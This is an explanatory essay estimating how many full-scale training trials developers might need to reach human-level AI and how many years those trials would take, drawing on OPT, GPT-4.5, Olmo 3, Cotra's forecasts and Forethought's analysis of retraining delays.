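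Meta published a logbook for its language model OPT in 2022. According to López-Rauhut and colleagues, it contains informal comments that the developers made as they worked, but does not record how much computing each incident wasted. Such a logbook can show that a run had problems. A reader would also need to know how far each attempt got and which saved copy the developers went back to in order to work out how many runs' worth of work the problems wasted.

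### GPT-4.5 and its successor

GPT-4.5 is a more recent case of a very large run that may have fallen short of its purpose. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably intended it to be GPT-5. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and gave the name GPT-5 to a later model.

Epoch suggests that OpenAI could have applied its new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 but chose a smaller model to save time. Post-training a model of GPT-4.5's size would have required more experiments, each slower and more expensive, at a time when Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming. Epoch also thinks the methods were not yet ready for that scale.

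If Epoch is right, OpenAI needed at least two attempts to produce a model it was willing to call GPT-5. The second attempt had a cheaper final run, but it may have cost more to develop. Epoch considers it likely that GPT-5 took more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and notes that OpenAI's R&D spending on computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

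Counting only crashed or abandoned runs would miss many unsuccessful trials, as GPT-4.5 shows. A run can finish without technical trouble and produce a model that people use, yet lead its developer to try a different approach. To identify these trials, outsiders would also need to know what the developer had hoped for, which companies rarely announce in advance.

### How developers avoid repeating full-scale runs

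Developers can use scaling laws to extrapolate from small models to large ones. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers at a workshop on GPT-3 were impressed by how regularly models seemed to improve with scale. One said the growth in ability "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

The computing saved by using smaller experiments depends on how small they can be and still predict the full-size result. If a test must be at least a tenth as large as the final run to be reliable, the computing for one full run is enough for at most ten tests. Companies call the larger experiments before a final run "derisking runs" because they are meant to find problems before the company commits most of the money.

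Developers also have to choose settings for the large model, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low makes the model learn slowly. The best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In Brown and colleagues' models, the learning rate fell from 6×10⁻⁴ at 125 million parameters to 1.2×10⁻⁴ at 6.7 billion, while the batch size rose from half a million tokens to 2 million. A developer who knows how the best values change with size can calculate them for a model too expensive to train several times. Otherwise, finding them might take several large runs.

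When a large run does go wrong, developers can return to a saved copy or alter the network, as OpenAI did. They can also use one pretrained model as the base for several products. The Allen Institute made two versions of Olmo 3 from each base model, one that follows instructions and one that reasons at length before it answers. For the larger size, the base took 1.12 million chip-hours to train. The additional training took about 97,000 chip-hours (9% of the base's total) for the reasoning version and 7,000 (0.6%) for the other.

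OpenAI's early reasoning models also seem to have needed little computing compared with their base models. To estimate OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the reasoning training took between 1% and 30% as much computing as training the base models. The range is wide because outsiders know little about these runs.

Reusing a base model lets developers make many attempts at the later stages of training. Olmo 3's developers spent 97.1% of the computing for preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, on development. If each experiment had been as large as the final run, that would have been about 34 attempts. The share was 97.5% for the stage after pretraining in which they trained the model on selected data, which would have been about 40 attempts on the same assumption.

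In McCluskey's terms, these attempts are all later rounds of one trial. That is a reason to expect a developer to need fewer full trials than it has ideas to test, if the base model can learn what the developer wants.

### Where small experiments mislead

Some improvements help small models only a little but large models a great deal, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. A developer who had tested the Transformer only in small models would have greatly underestimated its advantage.

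A small test can even favour the wrong design. Suppose that design B is half as efficient as design A in an experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP, but gains 50% on A with every tenfold increase in computing:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Efficiency of B relative to A |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.5 |
| 10²¹ | 0.75 |
| 10²² | 1.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 5.7 |

A developer who tested both designs only at 10²⁰ FLOP would reject the one that is almost six times better at full scale. Tests at both 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP would reveal the trend, if it continued, but not an advantage that first appears at 10²⁵.

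GPT-3 provides a real example of an ability that is easy to overlook in small models. When shown a few examples of a task in ordinary text, it could often do the task without further training. Brown and colleagues found that larger models gained more from such examples. An experimenter with only the smallest version would have had little reason to think that this way of using a model was important. Here too the improvement was gradual across the eight model sizes, and the developers expected it because earlier models had already shown the ability in a weak form.

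Large systems also contain many design choices that nobody has tested properly. Berner and colleagues wrote that experiments on OpenAI Five were too big and expensive to investigate every detail, and that they had made some major choices for historical reasons or after a preliminary look. The system worked, but if it had failed, they would have had many possible causes to examine, and confirming some of them could have required another long run.

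Adding stages of training makes this harder. Morrison and colleagues found that development took about half of the computing for an earlier series of models and 82% for Olmo 3. They attribute the increase to the number of stages. A process that only pretrains a model has one main cycle of experiments, while theirs had at least six. They expect the share to keep rising as developers add more stages.

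*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as an open question whether using more computing for training also requires using more for experiments. If small tests stay informative at any scale, experiments should take a smaller share of the budget as final runs grow. If developers must keep their tests at a fixed fraction of the final size, the computing used for experiments will grow as fast as the computing used for final runs. Olmo 3 is much smaller than OpenAI's models, and development took a similar share of its budget. This fits the second possibility, but the projects differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence.

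### Model generations and trials

For a familiar kind of language model, the evidence is consistent with one to three full-size pretraining runs per generation. GPT-3 probably took one, and Olmo 3 had enough computing power for about three at most. OpenAI's 2024 budget would have allowed about a dozen, but only if the company gave up nearly all its other research. Judging by Moshi, an unfamiliar design may take up to about ten large runs, at least when researchers can start from a working language model. Byrnes's one or two runs are therefore realistic for a developer improving a method that already works.

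These projects all had less ambitious goals than adult-level generality, so the number of runs they needed reflects how hard those goals were. A developer might need only one run per generation and still need ten generations to reach human level. By McCluskey's definition, that would be ten trials, or fewer if the early generations were too small to count.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to increase the computing used for training about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. At that rate, all the earlier versions together use about 1% as much computing as the newest, so they resemble the small-scale experiments before a final run more than a series of equal attempts.

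Whether a past model was a full-scale trial therefore depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. With Carlsmith's median, OpenAI Five falls within the range for one trial and GPT-3 used at least three times as much computing as the top of that range. Both were then full-scale trials that did not reach adult generality, and developers have been running such failed trials since at least 2018. With McCluskey's midpoint, GPT-3 was at most about a thousandth of full size and OpenAI Five less than a four-thousandth, so neither would count as a trial and the search he described would have barely begun.

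## How many trials can run at the same time

A developer can run several trials at once only if it can pay for the machines, and will want to only if no trial depends on the results of another. McCluskey predicted few parallel trials at first and more later, but he considered only money.

### Growth in what developers can afford

The number of trials a developer can afford depends on its budget, the price of computing, and the efficiency of its methods, since a more efficient method makes the same trial cheaper.

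McCluskey forecast that the cost of computing for AI would fall about tenfold per decade until some time after 2030, so that a dollar would buy 26% more each year. He reasoned that chips get cheaper as manufacturers ship more of them and gain experience. Nvidia's sales suggested that shipments of AI hardware were growing by 15% to 100% a year. He attributed much of Nvidia's recent growth to fads, and chose roughly 15% as his median because Moore's law had not required faster growth.

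Prices have fallen faster than he forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar rises tenfold in about six years. The rate is the same over a longer period, since Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. These figures use purchase prices and the chips' rated speeds. But the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was tight, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

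Budgets have grown faster still. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and committed about $50 billion for 2026. The 2026 budget equals the cost of a hundred runs the size of Grok 4, though it must also pay for the computing that OpenAI's customers use. The cost of the largest runs has risen roughly tenfold every five years, from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025. That is much slower than the pace Carey found in 2018, when the cost of the largest AI experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He calculated that at that pace a single experiment would cost $20 billion within about four years, as much as Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year, and that private companies could not keep up the pace beyond that.

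Better methods have helped about as much as bigger budgets. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval is five to fourteen months, equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold gain in efficiency each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that outperformed Meta's Llama 3 with a tenth of the computing.

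| Component | McCluskey's forecast | Later estimate | Years to a tenfold gain at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.26 times a year | 1.49 times a year | 5.8 |
| Budget | Growth, but no figure | About 3 times (OpenAI, 2025 to 2026) | 2 |
| Efficiency of methods | No figure | About 3 times a year | 2.1 |

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If its methods also became three times as efficient, it could run about twelve times as many trials of a fixed size as a year earlier. McCluskey expected falling prices to produce a gain of that size in about a decade.

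A twelvefold increase is probably too high for research alone, because OpenAI used a growing share of its machines to serve customers. Its R&D spending on computing was about 1.8 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. If each dollar also bought 49% more computing, that would pay for 2.7 times as many trials of a fixed size, or eight times as many after the gain in efficiency. The efficiency estimates are based on language models that developers already know how to build, and a human-level system with a new design might not benefit from the same improvements.

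### Cotra's growth rates

Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI assumed growth rates for the same components. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how accurate those rates were. It relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch's figures, it grew 10.7-fold a year, with computing for the largest training runs growing 3.6-fold and efficiency 3.0-fold. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence, since the forecast includes gains in efficiency and Epoch's figure covers only the amount of computing.

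The forecasters were close on spending and prices, but they expected efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by 200%. Cotra had said she spent less time on efficiency than on any other component. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly towards a narrow test like image recognition, but nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI that way. Later research found that the measured rate of improvement varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching the 2012 program had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for it.

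When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. In the model, a developer succeeds once it has enough effective compute, so the forecast doesn't separately account for a series of failed trials.

The 3.6 also overstates how fast the number of parallel trials can grow, because part of it comes from training runs getting longer. A developer that keeps the same machines running for twice as long doubles the computing in a run, but it can't run any more trials at once. Epoch has separately estimated that runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. If the 3.6 includes lengthening at that rate, the computing power used for the largest run grew by a factor of only 2.6 a year.

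Larger budgets also add no parallel trials if each trial grows as fast as the budget. The largest language-model runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while OpenAI's total computing power grew fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI could do no more of the largest runs at once than before, and perhaps slightly fewer. It could run more trials at once only if the size of a trial stayed fixed, as in McCluskey's estimate.

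### How many trials present machines could run

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same rated speed. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Some of these are very uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch says one million H100 equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

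OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025. If that half ran at 25% of its rated speed, it could do about 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP in three months. The table shows how many trials could run at the same time with that much computing, for several estimates of the FLOP per trial, assuming each trial takes three months.

| Estimate of one trial | FLOP per trial | Trials OpenAI could run at once |
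|---|---|---|
| McCluskey's upbringing, Carlsmith's brain | 3×10²² to 10²³ | 17,000 to 57,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10²⁴ | 1,700 |
| Carey | 6×10²⁶ | 3 |
| McCluskey's midpoint | 3×10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 2 to 6 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁷ | 2 |
| McCluskey's upbringing, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' brain | 3×10²⁷ to 10²⁹ | Less than 1 |

If each trial took a year, OpenAI could run four times as many at once on the same machines, but it would not finish any more per year.

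McCluskey expected few trials to run in parallel at first, and that still holds at his midpoint. At Carlsmith's brain estimate, however, OpenAI could run all of McCluskey's "thousands" of trials at once. Money would then hardly limit the search, and its length would depend on how many trials had to wait for earlier results.

Other organisations own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which around 16 million were running if installation takes three months. At McCluskey's midpoint, all the running chips could handle about 30 to 100 trials at once, but only if their owners used them for nothing else.

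Leading developers can't keep quadrupling their computing power for long without a much larger chip industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To quadruple the total each year, investors would have to more than double their spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Growth has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly six times in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

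### Independent trials

Independent trials are attempts whose chances of success don't depend on one another's results. If each has a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The probability of success is the same whether the developer starts all the trials on one day or runs them one after another. Running them together saves time but can waste money, because a developer who runs them in sequence can stop after the first success. The table assumes that each trial takes two years and that the developer continues until one succeeds.

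| Trials in each round | Average number of rounds | Average time | Average number of trials paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 years | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 21 years | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 3.2 years | 158 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2 years | 1,000 |

Running ten trials at a time takes about a tenth as long as running them one by one and costs only 5% more. Going from 100 at a time to 1,000 saves little more than a year and costs over six times as much. So even a rich developer would have little reason to run 1,000 trials at once, unless each had much less than a 1% chance of success.

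McCluskey gave an example that fits this kind of search. He thought researchers could have discovered AlphaGo Zero by trial and error, using 2020 hardware and what they knew about machine learning in 2015. If human-level AI is like that, the necessary ideas already exist, and developers mostly need enough computing power to test many combinations of them.

### Rival developers as parallel trials

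Competing companies run their own trials, so no single company has to pay for all of them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists over 30 models that had been trained by June 2025 with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4. Some developers kept the amount secret, so Epoch AI inferred which of their models passed the threshold by comparing their test scores with those of models known to be above it. There are fewer developers than models, because some developers trained several.

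The number of large models is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. All of these models are larger than a full-scale trial under Carlsmith's brain estimate, but under McCluskey's midpoint, a model of 10²⁶ FLOP is only a third of the minimum size.

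Trials spread across competitors add less to the search than the same number in one organisation, because companies share results imperfectly. If five developers each test the same 20 designs in secret, they run 100 trials but test only 20 designs. If each design has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, compared with 63% for 100 different designs. Companies can learn from one another's successful products, but they seldom publish their failures, so competitors may repeat them.

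Even different designs may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the developers share a mistaken assumption that makes every trial fail, and that otherwise each trial has a 2% chance of success. The average chance per trial is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 trials succeeds is now only 43%, and no number of parallel trials can raise it above 50%. Developers who ran the trials in sequence might notice the pattern of failure and drop the assumption. Leading language models all use some version of the Transformer, so their developers could easily share such a mistake.

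### Cumulative trials

Trials are cumulative when each design builds on what earlier trials revealed. Suppose the first trial has a 1% chance of success, and each failure teaches the developer enough to double the chance for the next. Seven trials in sequence then have chances of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 82%. If all seven start together, each has a 1% chance, and the probability that at least one succeeds is only 7%. The developer would need to run 173 trials at once to reach 82%.

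Extra machines still help a little. If the developer runs ten trials in each round and each trial's chance of success doubles only between rounds, four rounds give a 79% chance of at least one success. At two years per trial, this takes eight years instead of fourteen, but uses 40 trials instead of seven.

Most searches would contain both kinds of trial. If the developer's capacity stays fixed, a simple formula gives the total time:

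time = N × T × [(1 − f) + f/k]

N is the number of trials, T is the wall-clock time of each, f is the fraction that can run in parallel, and k is the number the developer can run at once. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much additional processors can speed up a program. For 100 trials of two years each, the formula gives:

| Fraction that can run in parallel (f) | One at a time | Capacity of 10 | Capacity of 100 |
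|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 years | 200 years | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 200 years | 110 years | 101 years |
| 0.9 | 200 years | 38 years | 22 years |
| 0.99 | 200 years | 22 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 200 years | 20 years | 2 years |

With a capacity of 100 and f at 0.9, ten trials have to run one after another, which takes 20 years, and the other 90 fit into a single two-year round, so the search takes 22 years. More machines would not shorten the search. If f is 0.99, only one trial has to run separately and the search takes four years. A developer with a capacity of 10 would gain as much from raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 as from buying ten times as many machines.

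### How much of a search can run in parallel

Past projects included some trials that could run at the same time and others that had to run in order. OpenAI could have trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 at once, and Kyutai could have run most of its 80 ablation studies for Moshi side by side, because each tested a separate change. The surgeries on OpenAI Five had to happen in order because each one altered the network from the previous one. Generations of a model are also trained in order when developers use what they learned from one to design the next.

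Full-scale trials are probably harder to run in parallel than small experiments. When a trial is expensive, the developer has a strong reason to wait for any result that might improve it. A developer may run thousands of small experiments at once but full-scale trials one at a time. In that case, the fraction f could be close to 1 for all experiments together but close to 0 for full-scale trials.

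People working in parallel may also duplicate one another's work or compete for the same discoveries, which Forethought calls the "stepping on toes" effect. A simple model is that k times as much simultaneous effort produces progress kˢ times as fast, where s is between 0 and 1. If s is 1, there is no penalty. If s is 0.75, a hundred times the effort makes progress about 32 times as fast, and if s is 0.5, ten times as fast. In the example of 100 trials and a capacity of 100, an f of 0.9 has the same effect as an s of about 0.48, and an f of 0.99 has the same effect as an s of about 0.85.

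Forethought left this penalty out of its projections but estimated the overall return on research. Its best guess was that each time researchers double the total work done so far, AI software doubles in effectiveness one to four times. It lowered that range to between half a doubling and two doublings if computing power for experiments doesn't grow. Both ranges combine the effects of duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so they don't show how large the penalty is. But the lower range suggests that researchers make much less progress if they can't also run more experiments.

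### Shorter rounds

When trials have to run in sequence, a developer can still save time by making each one shorter. Forethought gives the example of training methods that become 30 times as efficient. A developer could use the whole gain to train a larger system, or make the system ten times larger and finish the run in a third of the time. If ten trials would take two years each, making each one 10% shorter than the last would cut the total from 20 years to 13. These savings eventually run out if training still needs a minimum number of updates, done one after another.

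Forethought also expects automated researchers to watch experiments constantly and end each one as soon as they have the important results. Suppose a developer starts 100 trials, stops the worst 90 after a tenth of the run and completes the other ten. This takes as much computing as 19 full trials, so the developer can compare far more designs in one round for the same money. It works only if early results predict later performance, because the developer would otherwise stop designs that learn slowly at first but end up best.

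## From a number of trials to a number of years

A thousand trials of two human-equivalent years each would take 2,000 years on one machine as fast as a brain. McCluskey expected the search to take only 10 to 30 years, because developers could run more trials at once as computing became cheaper and they became richer. He gave no formula, but a simple one gives a result close to his range. It also explains why forecasters can disagree enormously about the number of trials but much less about the number of years.

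### A formula for growing capacity

The formula needs four quantities:

- N is the number of trials.
- T is the computing that each trial takes, in human-equivalent years.
- k₀ is the developer's capacity at the start, as a multiple of human-equivalent compute. If each trial runs on one human-equivalent machine, k₀ is also the number of trials the developer can run at once.
- g is the continuous rate at which capacity grows. If capacity grows by a factor F each year, g is ln F, the natural logarithm of F.

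After t years, capacity has grown to k₀ × e^(gt). Adding up the capacity over all the years from the start to year t gives the total computing done by then:

computing done = k₀ × (e^(gt) − 1)/g

The search needs N × T human-equivalent years of computing. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for t gives:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gTN/k₀)

If capacity does not grow at all, the time is simply TN/k₀, as in the fixed-capacity formula when every trial can run in parallel.

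The result is approximate because it counts computing rather than finished trials. When the developer has done N trials' worth of computing, some of that work belongs to trials that are still running. Waiting for the last batch to finish adds at most the wall-clock time of one trial. That is two years if a trial of two human-equivalent years runs on one human-equivalent machine, and less if several machines share the work. The formula also assumes that a trial can start whenever a machine is free, without waiting for another trial's result.

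### McCluskey's range from his own inputs

At McCluskey's start date, k₀ is 1 by definition. The middle of his estimate for a trial is 2 human-equivalent years. If costs fall tenfold per decade, as he forecasts, and the budget stays constant, g is 0.23. The table compares this case with running trials one at a time on a single human-equivalent machine, and with capacity that triples every year, which makes g 1.10.

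| Number of trials | One at a time (years) | Capacity grows tenfold a decade (years) | Capacity triples every year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 200 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 27 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 million | 57 | 13 |

With tenfold growth per decade, 10 to 1,000 trials take about 7 to 27 years, or up to two years longer if the wait for the last batch is included. This is close to McCluskey's 10 to 30 years. If each tenfold fall takes 12 years, the slow end of his range, then 10, 100 and 1,000 trials take 8, 19 and 31 years, which is even closer to his 10 to 30. If each fall takes 4 years, the fast end, they take 4, 8 and 12 years.

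The formula also fits his expectation that few trials would run in parallel at first and more would after a decade. With 100 trials and tenfold growth, the developer does about 20 trials' worth of computing in the first ten years and the other 80 in less than seven more years.

McCluskey may not have reached his range this way. He expected computing to get cheaper and developers to have more money to spend, and growing budgets would shorten all these times. But his range is still consistent with his other numbers if most of the trials can run in parallel.

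Tripling every year is closer to recent experience, since OpenAI could have paid for about 2.7 times as many trials of a fixed size in 2025 as in 2024. With yearly tripling, even a thousand trials would take only about seven years.

### Why the number of trials matters so little

N appears only inside the logarithm, so once the search is long enough for capacity to have grown several times over, ten times as many trials adds a fixed number of years, ln(10)/g. This is 10 years when capacity grows tenfold a decade and 2.1 years when it triples annually. The high end of McCluskey's guess is a hundred times the low end, which adds about 20 years at the slower rate and 4 at the faster one. A million trials, Cannell's number, would take longer than modern humans have existed if run one at a time, but with growing capacity they would take 57 years at the slower rate or 13 at the faster one.

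The same is true of the computing per trial, because the formula contains only the product of T and N. For 100 trials at the slower rate, 1 human-equivalent year per trial gives 14 years, and 3 gives 18.

Luck also affects the timeline less than it would if trials ran one at a time. If each trial has a 1% chance of success, a developer has a 10% chance of succeeding within 11 trials and a 90% chance within about 229. Those would take 22 and 458 years one at a time, but 8 and 20 years if the number of trials run per year grows tenfold each decade.

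These estimates depend on growth continuing at the same pace. Suppose capacity triples every year for five years and then grows only tenfold a decade because the chip industry cannot keep up. A thousand trials would then take about 9 years instead of 7, and a million would take 38 instead of 13. The delay is shorter for a thousand trials because the developer would have done much of the work, or built the capacity for it, before growth slowed.

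The calculation also assumes that the size of a trial stays fixed. If developers make each trial larger as fast as their capacity grows, as they have recently done with their biggest runs, the effective growth rate is zero. The search then takes 20, 200 or 2,000 years, as in the column for one trial at a time.

Better methods shorten the searches. If we include OpenAI's recent gains in efficiency, the number of trials it can run grows about eightfold a year, and the three searches take roughly 2, 3 and 4 years. A new design might not benefit as much from those gains.

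Developers also now start from a capacity above 1, unless the brain needs much more computing than McCluskey's midpoint implies. OpenAI used half its machines for research in 2025, and at that midpoint, that half supplied about 20 times human-equivalent compute. If that capacity tripled every year, OpenAI could do the computing for 10 trials in eight months, 100 in a little over two years and 1,000 in a little over four. At Carlsmith's median estimate, the same machines supplied about 200,000 times human-equivalent compute, enough to do the computing for 1,000 trials in four days.

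### A minimum that money cannot remove

If some trials have to wait for the results of others, more machines cannot shorten the search indefinitely. The minimum time is:

minimum time = D × (w + a)

D is the serial depth, the number of rounds that must follow one another. Each round takes a wall-clock time w for training, then a time a for people to test the system, work out why it failed and design the next one. The rounds therefore take at least D(w + a) in total. The search takes at least that long or as long as the computing takes, whichever is greater.

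Suppose a developer needs 100 trials, run in ten rounds. Each round takes a year, with six months for training (about as long as a leading run takes now) and six for analysis and redesign. The ten rounds therefore take 10 years, even if computing capacity triples every year and would be enough for all 100 trials within 5. Starting with ten times as much capacity would shorten the computing time to 3 years, but the ten rounds would still take 10.

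The table gives the minimum length of a search with 100 trials for several serial depths, assuming that each round takes a year.

| Serial depth | Capacity grows tenfold a decade (years) | Capacity triples every year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If computing capacity grows slowly, up to 17 rounds can run one after another in the time the computing would take anyway, but if it grows fast, only five can. McCluskey could therefore leave serial depth out of his estimate without much error if he expected slow growth, but a forecaster who uses recent growth rates needs to include it.

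A real search could take longer than the table implies, because a developer may have too little computing power in early rounds and more than it needs later. In the example with ten rounds of ten trials, the first round needs 20 human-equivalent years of computing. A developer that starts with one human-equivalent machine would take almost three years to finish that round, instead of six months. By the second round it would have enough capacity to finish the training in six months, and the whole search would take about 12 years.

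The time between trials may matter more than the time spent training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) puts the training time for a leading model at about three months and the gap between frontier model releases at one to two years. If each trial takes as long as that gap, ten trials take 10 to 20 years, and instant training would save only about two and a half years.

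The gap between releases is an imperfect measure of how long a round takes. Developers improve their methods while a model is training, so the two steps overlap. They also time releases for commercial reasons, and a developer searching for human-level AI doesn't have to release each failed attempt. But the comparison suggests that faster ways to test a system and decide what to change would help more than faster chips.

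McCluskey's 10 to 30 years would fit 5 to 30 rounds of trials, each lasting one to two years. If his high guess of a thousand trials is right, developers would have to run dozens in parallel in an average round and learn enough from each round to make the next much more promising.

### Byrnes's estimate of under five years

Byrnes thought it plausible that training runs would delay transformative AI by less than five years. At his estimate of 140 days per run, five years is enough for 13 consecutive runs. He guessed that only one or two would be needed, which would take 140 to 280 days, so five years leaves ample room for slower training or several failed runs.

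Counting the time for analysis and redesign makes the margin smaller. With six months of work after each run, a round takes about 320 days, and five complete rounds fit into five years. With a year, three fit. Byrnes could leave this time out because he assumed that researchers would already understand the algorithm and would settle most questions in small studies. If they had to discover something important from each full-scale run, his limit would allow only a few discoveries.

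*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* allows time for engineering as well as training. Byrnes expected that a new kind of learning algorithm would need new software tools, perhaps new chips, and people trained to use them. For comparison, he noted that deep neural networks took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made them popular in 2012, to GPT-2, OpenAI's billion-parameter language model, in 2019. He thought a new algorithm might need only three to six years, because the money, the data centres and much of the expertise already exist. Including training time, he suggested that developers could plausibly have widely used, industrial-scale systems less than ten years after they understood the algorithm.

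Byrnes's total is therefore closer to McCluskey's range than you might expect from one or two trials. But McCluskey counted from the first affordable hardware, while Byrnes counted from the discovery of the algorithm, which could come much later.

### Retraining when AI does the research

The minimum time would fall if AI systems took over AI research, because they could analyse results and design new systems faster than people. AI would improve AI software, and the improved AI would then do this faster, a feedback loop that forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. A possible objection is that each new generation would still need months of training from scratch. Forethought examined how much this would slow progress.

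The analysis uses a standard model of technological growth in which research improves software but further improvements get harder to find. Its author's best guess was that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

That answer leaves out retraining. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can halve training time by using one doubling of training efficiency to shorten the run instead of improving the model. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

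The total calendar time is the sum of the times each doubling takes. If the pace doubles every n doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a month. With n = 5, each doubling is 13% shorter than the last, and even an endless series takes only 7.7 months. With n = 6, each is 11% shorter and the series takes 9.2 months, which is 19% longer.

Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace would double each time software doubles, retraining means that software has to double twice before the pace doubles. The series in the example then takes 3.4 months instead of 2.

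The author also built simple spreadsheet models in which the delays are much larger. They start just after a developer has used 10²⁹ FLOP to train an AI that can do all AI research. At that point, software efficiency doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version with retraining, half of the computing goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. In the version without it, all the computing goes to research and the AI benefits from each discovery immediately. The table gives the months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. In reality, progress would reach some limit before then.

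| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining (months) | Retraining, first run of 30 days (months) | Retraining, first run of 100 days (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take about twice as long if the initial run lasted 30 days and about three times as long if it lasted 100 days. Most of the delay occurs early on. After 60 days, each new operation contributes as much as four of the original ones, but the AI's total training has grown by only 60%, because most of it is still the developer's earlier training.

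The theoretical result is much lower because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so training is already short by the time software is improving ten times as fast. The spreadsheets assume that full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes one or three months. Which estimate is closer to the truth therefore depends on how gradually research is automated.

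Forethought describes the analysis as a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods. Some of its numbers are also inconsistent. After 200 days, the effective amount of training is 13 times its starting level in a table but 100 times in the text. The theoretical result holds only if training parallelises well enough for runs to keep getting shorter. If each run needs a minimum number of updates, retraining could cause a much longer delay. But the analysis leaves out improvements that don't require a new model, such as better post-training and more efficient ways to run an existing one, which could speed up progress.

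Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the theoretical adjustment for retraining into a larger model and ran it many times with different assumptions. Retraining hardly changed the results. The chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one was 57% with the adjustment and 56% without it. One reason the chance did not fall is that the adjustment also works in reverse. When progress slows, developers can let training take longer, which makes the slowdown more gradual. Another reason is that the model's estimate of the initial speed already included present training times.

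They gave five as a rough median for the number of times software must double before the pace doubles, but the model's median parameter values imply about 20. With those values, retraining would raise the number to 21, a delay of only about 5%. They warned against trusting the specific numbers and called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

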